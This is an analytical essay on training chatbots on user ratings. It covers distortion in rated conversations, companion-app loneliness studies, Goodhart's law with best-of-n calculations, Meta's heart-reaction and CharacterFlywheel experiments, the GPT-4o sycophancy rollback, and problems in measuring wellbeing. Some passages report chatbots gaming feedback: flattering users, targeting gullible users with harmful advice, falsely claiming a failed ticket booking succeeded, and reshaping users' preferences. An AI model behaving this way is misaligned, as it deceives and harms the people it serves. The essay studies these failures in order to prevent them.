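Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have become worse, or people may have begun to trust it with more. The rise may also be a side effect of models making fewer simple mistakes, since fewer people would then click thumbs-down because their code didn't run, and personal conversations would become a larger share of the ratings. In that case, a company that trains on ratings would be learning more and more from the conversations where ratings are least reliable.

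Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would correct the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, such as a firm verdict on a moral question that the user should settle for herself. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a grader marked the disempowering ones.

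The researchers next drew some of these answers, scored them with a preference model and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers gives the preference model more influence over the result. Suppose half of the answers to a question are disempowering and the researchers draw four. A preference model that always scored disempowering answers below the others would select one only if all four were disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A model whose scores were unrelated to whether an answer was disempowering would select a disempowering answer half the time, however many were drawn.

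Giving Anthropic's preference model more influence barely changed the share of disempowering answers, much as with the model that ignored disempowerment. The thumbs-up ratings suggested a worse result, so training on a preference model of this kind is probably safer than training on raw clicks, but it would leave disempowering answers about as common as before. The grader was noisy and sometimes labelled answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The questions were also artificial, so the test shows what this preference model rewards on questions meant to provoke disempowering answers, and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

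### Companionship and loneliness

Most of the evidence on companion apps concerns how much people use them, so it is more relevant to retention than to ratings. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

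People who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, whether researchers identified companionship use from people's stated reasons, their descriptions of the relationship or their chat histories. Among those who gave companionship as their main reason, the gap was larger for people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal. But people who used chatbots more intensively for any purpose reported higher wellbeing, though this link was absent among those who shared their chats. The purpose of use therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

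These findings all come from one survey taken at one time. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and people with few close friends tend to be less happy anyway. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether using chatbots this way lowered anyone's wellbeing. Even with its "may", the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal direction that a single survey can't establish. The survey does count against the hope that a chatbot makes up for missing friends, because isolated people who used one for companionship were no closer to the wellbeing of well-connected people than isolated people who didn't.

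Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed their participants again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions*. Of 1,182 people, 439 completed the second survey, and 331 of those were still using chatbots. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to have kept using it. After controlling for earlier wellbeing and current use, the researchers found no significant direct link between how much people had used it at the start and their wellbeing a year later.

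They did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. To get the size of the combined link, one multiplies the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would, by this route, have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference too small to notice. A single survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and final wellbeing, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Since 63% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, those who did may be unusual.

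Other long studies have had similar results. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries, in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and may have become somewhat lonelier as a result. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on research led by Aalto University, covering two years, which found that companions comforted users in the short term but also found signs that users withdrew from important relationships. None of these studies assigned anyone to use a companion. From their results, it is fairly likely that loneliness leads to companion use, and possible that companion use adds a little to loneliness.

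The best contrary evidence is that chatbots can relieve loneliness. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people in his group's studies felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. This happened each time they used it over a week, and the loneliest people benefited most. He adds that other technologies have not been shown to reduce loneliness. But people woke up the next day as lonely as they had been the day before.

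Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replies in the same discussion that if the relief wears off overnight and people come back for more, that suggests an addictive technology. This inference seems hasty, because a painkiller also wears off, and a person with chronic pain is still better off for having taken it. For the housebound widower, feeling less lonely for an hour every evening adds up to a good deal over a year, and a hedonist would count all of it towards his wellbeing. A high rating from him is accurate because he is rating how he felt during that hour.

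Epstein's worry would be justified if the mornings got worse, but a week is too short to find out. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a warm chatbot for four weeks ended up as lonely as those who used a cold one. The year-long studies suggest a small decline, but they can't separate it from the loneliness people started with. On present evidence, companions give many users real but brief relief, and nobody has shown that this relief builds up or that it causes serious harm. Much may depend on the app. De Freitas points out that his group tested what the technology can do, while the companies that sell it may have other incentives. He would like to see apps that encourage users to go out and talk to people.

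### Where satisfaction is a fair guide

Satisfaction seems to track some parts of wellbeing better than others. Marker, Lehman and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, looked for signs of wellbeing in book reviews and compared them with the ratings. Ratings, and how positive the reviews sounded, were only loosely related to most kinds of wellbeing, and were more closely related to immediate pleasure than to lasting goods such as meaning. The weak relationship is surprising because each reviewer gave the rating and wrote the review together, so one would expect the two to agree far better than a thumbs-up agrees with how someone's life is going a year later. However, reviewers may exaggerate when they write that a novel gave their lives meaning, and novels, unlike chatbots, can't adapt to please the people using them. The study gives reason to be suspicious of ratings in general, but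 it doesn't measure how large the problem is for chatbots.

For many tasks, there is no need to doubt that satisfied users are better off. When Ruth asks for a spreadsheet formula, she sees at once whether it works, that is all she wants from it, and she will feel the same about it in a month, so her thumbs-up is excellent evidence. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Satisfaction becomes a worse guide the longer users take to learn how things went, and the more the answer itself affects what they believe about the outcome.

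| Task | When the user learns how it went | What a high rating shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spreadsheet formula | Within a minute | That it works |
| Choosing a television | After delivery | Little before delivery, a lot after |
| Writing a student's essay | At the exam, if she learned nothing | That she likes the essay |
| Company on a lonely evening | The same evening, for the loneliness; years later, for her friendships | That the evening was better |
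| Advice on leaving a partner | After months, or never | That the answer was welcome |

The evidence therefore supports Anderson and colleagues' idea of limiting preference training to tasks whose results users can judge immediately. The topic of a conversation is only a rough guide to which tasks those are. A better test is whether the user could have discovered a bad answer before rating it. A beginner may be delighted with code that runs perfectly but has a security hole, while someone who asks for help with a condolence letter can easily tell whether it sounds like her. A classifier that sorted conversations by topic would misclassify both.

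Many conversations also contain both kinds of task. When Ruth comes back for help with the message that ends her relationship, she can judge the wording well, and it may deserve its thumbs-up, but she can't yet judge whether to send it. If the company counts her click as a rating of a writing task, it will train the model to write fluent break-up messages without checking whether sending them was a good idea.

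### A trial that would settle the matter

In medicine, improving a measure that predicts an outcome may not improve the outcome itself. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Since then, researchers have been warier of relying on a substitute measure until trials have shown that improving it also improves the outcome.

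A trial of chatbots could follow the same rule. Researchers would recruit adults who often seek advice about their lives and randomly assign them to one of perhaps six versions of the same up-to-date model, which would differ in how strongly their training had rewarded immediate approval. Another group would agree not to use chatbots for personal matters, in return for payment or free access later. The chatbot users would rate their conversations as they went along. After one month, six months and a year, the researchers would ask all the groups about their wellbeing, their regrets and their progress towards aims they had written down at the start. With permission, they would also ask someone close to each participant a few questions, because the advice can affect that person too.

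The researchers would then have an average rating and an average later outcome for each version. If the versions with the highest ratings also left people best off, satisfaction would be a fair proxy for wellbeing in personal matters, and the case for overriding users' ratings would be weak. If the best-rated versions left people no better off, or worse off, companies would have little excuse for training on those ratings. Comparison with the group without chatbots would show whether any version does people more good than having none, which the trials so far have not settled.

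Such a trial would be hard to run. Some people in the group without chatbots would use one anyway, so researchers would have to compare people by assigned group, which would make any real effect look smaller. They would also need many participants, because effects on a person's life as a whole are likely to be small. And they couldn't ethically give a very flattering version to people in crisis, so the result would not apply to the users who may be most at risk.

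The largest companies already have most of what they would need to run a trial of how ratings relate to later outcomes. They test versions of their models on huge numbers of users and record the ratings, and they could ask volunteers among those users how they are doing a year later. The model tested would be out of date by then, but the results could still be useful because the relationship between ratings and later outcomes may change more slowly than the models do. Researchers could check this by repeating a smaller trial every year or two.

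## What happens when an imperfect score is optimised

Even if a trial found that people who rate a chatbot highly end up better off, that could stop being true once a company trained hard on ratings. Goodhart's law describes this risk: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording to 1996. The law doesn't cover when the damage starts or how bad it gets, but a short calculation can give an idea of both.

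### Picking the best of 32 answers

A chatbot can draft several answers to Ruth's question and send her the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of drafts, and use it to choose what users see and to produce training examples.

Each draft has a benefit V, the good it would do Ruth, and a pleasingness P, how much she would enjoy reading it. Nobody can observe V by itself. The company sees only the score, V + P. Both quantities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. V has a standard deviation of 1, P has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then:

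1. The variance of the score is 1 + σ² + 2ρσ.
2. The covariance of benefit with the score is 1 + ρσ.
3. A draft with score s therefore has an expected benefit of s × (1 + ρσ) / (1 + σ² + 2ρσ).
4. The best of n drafts has an expected score of m × √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

Putting the expected score from step 4 into step 3 gives

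expected benefit = m × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

For 32 drafts, m is about 2.07. If pleasingness varies as much as benefit and is uncorrelated with it (σ = 1, ρ = 0), the expected benefit is 1.46. That is less than the 2.07 the company would get by selecting on benefit directly, but Ruth is still much better off than with a random draft. If pleasingness varies twice as much as benefit and tends to be higher where benefit is lower (σ = 2, ρ = −0.6), the expected benefit is −0.26, and she would have been better off with a random draft. The company can't tell this from the scores, because the winning draft scores higher on average in the second case (3.34) than in the first (2.93).

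Whether selection helps or harms depends on ρσ, the average change in pleasingness when benefit rises by 1. In the second case ρσ is −1.2, so a draft that does one unit more good is on average 1.2 units less pleasing, and its score is 0.2 lower. Whenever ρσ is below −1, higher-scoring drafts do less good on average, and choosing from more drafts finds worse ones. Since ρ can't be lower than −1, this requires σ to be above 1, which means that drafts differ more in how much they please than in how much good they do. That is plausible for advice after a quarrel, but not for a spreadsheet formula, because users aren't pleased by a formula that doesn't work.

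### When a gain turns into a loss

In this model, benefit either keeps rising or keeps falling as drafts are added. In real training, benefit can rise at first and fall later. Adding a rare kind of answer to the harmless first case can produce this pattern. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is shameless flattery that has a benefit of −3 but scores 10, more than any ordinary draft is likely to score.

| Number of drafts | Pleasingness unrelated to benefit (σ = 1, ρ = 0) | Pleasingness in conflict with benefit (σ = 2, ρ = −0.6) | Unrelated, with rare flattery |
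|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 1.46 | −0.26 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.40 | −1.05 |

The flattery appears in about 3% of sets of 32 drafts, and an engineer who tested the system at that level would be pleased. When the system generates 1,000 drafts, the flattery appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it appears.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They show that the strong one is more likely when the error, meaning the gap between the measure and the goal, is often extreme. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and give an example where extreme errors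 still lead to overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller preference models on the labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The chatbot's score from the large model first rose and then fell.

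For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of the KL divergence), α is the early rate of gain, and β is how quickly errors offset that gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so a company that goes twice as far as the peak loses everything it had gained. The researchers fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

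Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the preference model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the model will keep giving them higher scores after extra length stops helping. More data and larger preference models reduced the problem.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find out how much the amount of data matters. They proved, and confirmed in experiments, that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

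√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the company allows. If K far exceeds log M, the extra training brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Even increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million, which doubles log M, raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

Both studies define the large preference model's scores as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture a further gap, between the choices people make and what they really want. Ruth's problem comes from that gap. A hundred million more ratings would help a company predict which responses people in her position will give a thumbs-up, but not whether they should leave their partners.

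### What happened when Meta trained on reactions

Companies have run into Goodhart's law with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on the heart reactions that users give to about 0.1% of its messages. Before Meta optimised for hearts, they looked like a good proxy. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Meta also had a model that predicted hearts, and across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

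Meta then added predicted hearts to its existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight on hearts it sometimes did so at every turn, while users were still talking. Its tone also became more cheerful, and both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where follow-up questions might have helped most.

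Meta had a similar experience with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions aimed at engagement, trained mainly on a preference model and tested on live users for a week at a time. For version 12, the preference model scored the new answers higher than the old ones in 70.7% of user conversations, a win rate well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%, and engagement rose again with later versions.

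Meta caught the failure because engagement was its goal and it could measure engagement within a week. Nie and colleagues report no comparable measure of wellbeing. If a version had raised engagement and made users lonelier, it would have counted as a success in these tests.

They also decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and not on the clarifying questions that came earlier. A model trained on those clicks would avoid asking Ruth what she hopes will change.

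### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they retrained it on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all situations.

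Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in all four settings tested. When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded support for it, the model encouraged them. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the risks. It agreed with political opinions however extreme they were. In the fourth setting, it tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to tell the user falsely that the booking had gone through.

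Not everyone rewards bad advice, so in the conversations about personal problems the researchers made only 2% of users do so. These users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice, even when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest possible reward, so training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

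This model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning behind harmful advice almost always described the advice as good for the user. A company that searched such reasoning for bad intentions would therefore mostly find expressions of concern for the user's wellbeing.

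These experiments show that targeting can happen, but not how often it does. Another language model simulated the users, the researchers chose situations in which bad advice would earn good ratings, and the largest model they tried had only 27 billion parameters. Meta's experiment with hearts has since shown that a chatbot trained on real users' reactions can learn to exploit them, though more mildly, but it did not test whether susceptible users fared worse.

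Newer evidence suggests that models adjust how much they agree depending on the person they are talking to. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited agreement, including many claims that called for correction. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This is a long way from manipulation, but a chatbot with a memory has the information it would need to target individual users.

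### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure from optimising an imperfect score in a consumer product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The earlier calculation shows how such changes can do harm together. Suppose the score is V + wP, where w is the weight on pleasingness. Selection then does harm when wρσ is below −1. With σ = 2 and ρ = −0.6, this means w above 0.83. If w starts at 0.4 and each of two changes adds 0.25, either change alone raises w to 0.65, where selection still helps, but both together raise it to 0.9, where selection does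 harm. OpenAI never published its weights, but this example fits its explanation that the changes did harm in combination.

OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, even though some staff were uneasy about it. The model had also done well on OpenAI's standard tests. In hands-on trials, which OpenAI called "vibe checks", some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time.

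The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a statement on Tuesday, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

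A longer account that Friday set out what OpenAI would change:

| What had gone wrong | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| No test for sycophancy before release | To add one |
| Good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts | To give hands-on testing more weight and let problems with behaviour block a launch |
| The A/B test could not reveal flattery | To improve its A/B tests and standard tests |
| Few outsiders tried the model first | To let volunteers try some updates early |
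| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance | To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

Of these, the power to block a launch matters most, because it lets staff overrule a score that everyone else is happy with. The early trials may add little, since volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. OpenAI also admitted it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

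It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI said only that they had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, doubt that human feedback generally makes models sycophantic. They examined three large datasets of people's choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%, with the rest tied. In a dataset from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

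But one of their results is evidence against relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When people made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points. In the five-country collection, it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters are more like ChatGPT's users, since they chose to use the site and asked their own questions.

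Even a slight preference can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreement with false beliefs correlates with high reward among the original model's answers. They start from the standard result that ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(b × reward), where b is the strength of training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 30% of answers agree with the user and their reward is 1 higher than that of the rest, the share that agree rises to 54% at b = 1 and 76% at b = 2. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief at first would change much less. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered.

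### Why a wellbeing score can fail in the same way

Facebook tried to avoid this problem in 2018, when it announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which it said were good for people's wellbeing, over passive scrolling. Engineers scored posts by their comments, shares and reactions, so the ranking system was still optimising a count of clicks and comments instead of wellbeing. Posts that make people angry score well on that count. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which staff warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

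A chatbot company could avoid that mistake by asking users directly how their lives are going. But a chatbot has more ways to affect the answer than a news feed does, because it talks to the person who will fill in the survey. An assistant trained to reduce regret a month after a big decision could give Ruth better advice. It could also spend the month assuring her that she was right to leave, or cheer her up just before the survey arrives. The company would record the same improvement in all three cases.

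Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally study AI systems that can change people's preferences. Most training methods assume that these preferences stay fixed, but a system rewarded for satisfying people may do better by making them easier to satisfy. In one example, a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly content with eating fast food, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

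In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it makes him love them, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, while leaving him alone scores 0. A system that maximises his total rating over three or more steps will therefore convert him, and his later ratings will show a satisfied user.

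Optimising for a longer-term target can reveal the harm done by clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to change people and benefit from having changed them. Carroll and colleagues show that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to do this.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each:

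| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | Changing her early makes later moments score well |
| Her wishes at the end | Any influence counts as success if she ends up content |
| Her wishes at the start | It may hold her to them after she has changed her mind |
| The wishes she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them |
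| Her wishes at each moment, without altering how they develop | Often the only safe choice is to do nothing |
| Her wishes at the next moment only | Clickbait still pays |
| One set of wishes that designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| Every version of her, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often the only safe choice is to do nothing |

A survey of regret after a month measures what Ruth wants at the end, while the aims she wrote down in the spring record what she wanted at the start. Using both would expose a conflict between them but wouldn't show which to trust, since she may have learned something in between. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence equally well, depending on the story attached to them. They take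 some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Several signals and guardrail metrics

One common remedy is to train on several signals. Averaging three preference models helps if they make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel out, but not if all three were trained on the preferences of people who like to be told they are right. Meta's experiment with hearts included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score still fell, because optimising a model for one reward leaves less room to improve it on the others.

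A new signal can add bias, particularly if it comes from an autograder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised one of these values. On average, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played that value down. The effect is modest, but a wellbeing rubric would probably emphasise empathy.

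Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts just enough reward from answers that agree with a false belief to stop training from making such agreement more common. It changes the trained model less than any other way of achieving this. It works well for arithmetic and settled facts, but in Ruth's case somebody would first have to establish whether her partner is manipulative.

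Guardrail metrics are stricter than weights, because no gain in the target can make up for a breach. Han and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to optimise for hearts only on condition that the helpfulness score stays high. But an average can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Imagine that 1% of a chatbot's answers about personal problems are harmful, and the company refuses to release any model with a higher rate. A new model gives harmful answers to 40% of the messages from the most susceptible 2% of users, and to 0.2% of everyone else's. Its overall rate is

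0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.996%

The new model passes. The company could check susceptible users separately, but only if it knows who they are, and the model may have learned to detect signs of susceptibility that nobody at the company has thought of.

A guardrail also becomes less useful once training depends on it. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and learned to talk people out of travelling, which the filter caught less reliably. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful advice. A company should therefore keep some of its guardrail metrics out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model.

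### Less pressure and fresh checks

A company can also limit how far it optimises the score. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does this, and Gao and colleagues found that it affected the true score in much the same way as stopping early. Meta's 65% limit is a cruder version. Both are easy to apply, and both help when further optimisation first increases the benefit and then reduces it.

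Limiting optimisation can't fix a score that favours worse outcomes from the start. When pleasingness conflicts with benefit, choosing from 4 drafts instead of 1,000 reduces the loss from 0.40 to 0.13, but no number of drafts gives a gain. The company also needs some measure of the real outcome to know where to stop. Meta could set its limit by watching engagement. For wellbeing, a company would need to know how users were doing weeks later.

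Fresh human judgments help because preference models go out of date. A model that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from September but only 57.5% of those from December, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on data up to December scored 74.2% on the December batch. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new judgments between rounds of training should raise the true score that a company can reach. But new raters will repeat any mistake the old ones made, so if people in general enjoy flattery, collecting more judgments more often won't reveal that it does harm.

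The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had an advantage over its users because they knew OpenAI's rules for how the model should behave and judged it against those rules. A preference for outside judgment may also explain why the preference model Sharma and colleagues tested did somewhat better than raw thumbs-ups. But no tester could find out how a user like Ruth was doing a month later.

A company could find out by asking a random sample of users and never training on their answers. If one version of a chatbot leaves 18% of advice-seekers with regrets and another leaves 24%, as in the earlier example, about 720 replies per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could have waited a month for the answers, though this would have been inconvenient. Each sample would include only about 14 of the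 most susceptible 2% of users, too few to show how that group was doing. To learn that, the company would have to survey far more people, or ask more often after conversations in which users seemed unusually dependent on the chatbot.

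## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to be a target?

Wellbeing covers a person's whole life, whereas a survey about regret covers one decision. A company that wanted to raise wellbeing would have to act on answers such as "6 out of 10". Those answers are accurate enough to show which of two chatbots leaves thousands of people better off. But to train on them, the company would need to know whether a single conversation helped a particular user, and the answers are far too noisy to show that.

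### How much error one answer contains

In psychology, a question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews the evidence on reliability. When interviewers asked people twice within an hour how satisfied they were with their lives, the two answers correlated at only 0.62. In studies that followed people for years, the estimated reliability of this single question was about 0.67 to 0.75.

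Longer questionnaires give more stable scores. *Psychological resource pathways to life satisfaction in South Africa and India* cites correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 for the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale when people retake it within two months. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, the correlation was still 0.66 after six years, and each item on its own was less stable than the total score.

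In the opening example, Ruth's life satisfaction fell from 7 to 5. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.7. The error in one answer then has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.7), or 1.1 points, and the error in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Roughly one in ten people whose lives had not changed would report a fall of two points or more.

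When a company averages thousands of answers, random errors cancel out, but an error that pushes everyone the same way remains. Well-known experiments from the 1980s seemed to show that people judge their whole lives by their mood at that moment. Lucas reports that such experiments averaged 11 people per group. Nine replications with much larger samples found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original size. A study of almost a million Americans found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Question order can still matter. People reported lower life satisfaction right after questions about politics, though one neutral question in between removed the effect.

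An effect of 0.15 is small by the standards of psychology but could be larger than any effect a new chatbot has on people's lives. A company that asked about life satisfaction at the end of a pleasant conversation might record a gain that was only good mood. It should send the survey at a time unrelated to when people use the product.

It is harder to check whether the answers measure wellbeing at all, because there is no true score to compare them with. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Low life satisfaction predicts suicidal behaviour, and people's own ratings correlate at 0.42 with ratings by those who know them. *Theory and Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Diener, Inglehart and Tay, 2012) found that scores stay stable when people's circumstances do and respond when those circumstances change.

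### What a 7 means

Two equally satisfied people may rate themselves differently on the same scale. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidelines for national statistics offices, recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with words only at the ends, because labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently. People also give higher ratings by phone than in person, and often lower ones online. In an annex, the OECD (2025) notes that a question about whether the things people do in life are worthwhile sounded in some languages like a question about their achievements, or about whether anything they did had a point.

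Random assignment solves most of this problem. If each version of a chatbot gets the same mix of generous and grudging raters, and of Finns and Mexicans, their rating habits cancel out when the versions are compared. The company doesn't need to compare its users in Japan with those in Brazil, which would reveal little. The method fails if the chatbot changes people's standards. A coach that persuaded Ruth to expect more from life might lower her answer from 7 to 6 even though nothing had got worse.

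Researchers also usually assume that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Suppose Ruth and another user would both score 5 with chatbot A, while with chatbot B she would score 2 and he would score 9. Chatbot B has the higher average, 5.5. But if each step below 5 represents twice as much wellbeing as each step above it, her three-step loss is worth 6 and his four-step gain is worth 4, so chatbot A is better.

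In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) score how far a scale departs from equal steps, from 0 (all steps are equal) to 1 (the whole scale collapses into a single jump). The scale in this example scores about 0.11, so even a slight departure can reverse a result when a chatbot helps some users and harms others. In the paper's experiments, people's use of scales was only mildly uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing and found that a plausible amount of unevenness could reverse about 25% of the results. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were much less likely to reverse. About 95% of results significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing of the steps, but results that had only just reached significance could easily lose it.

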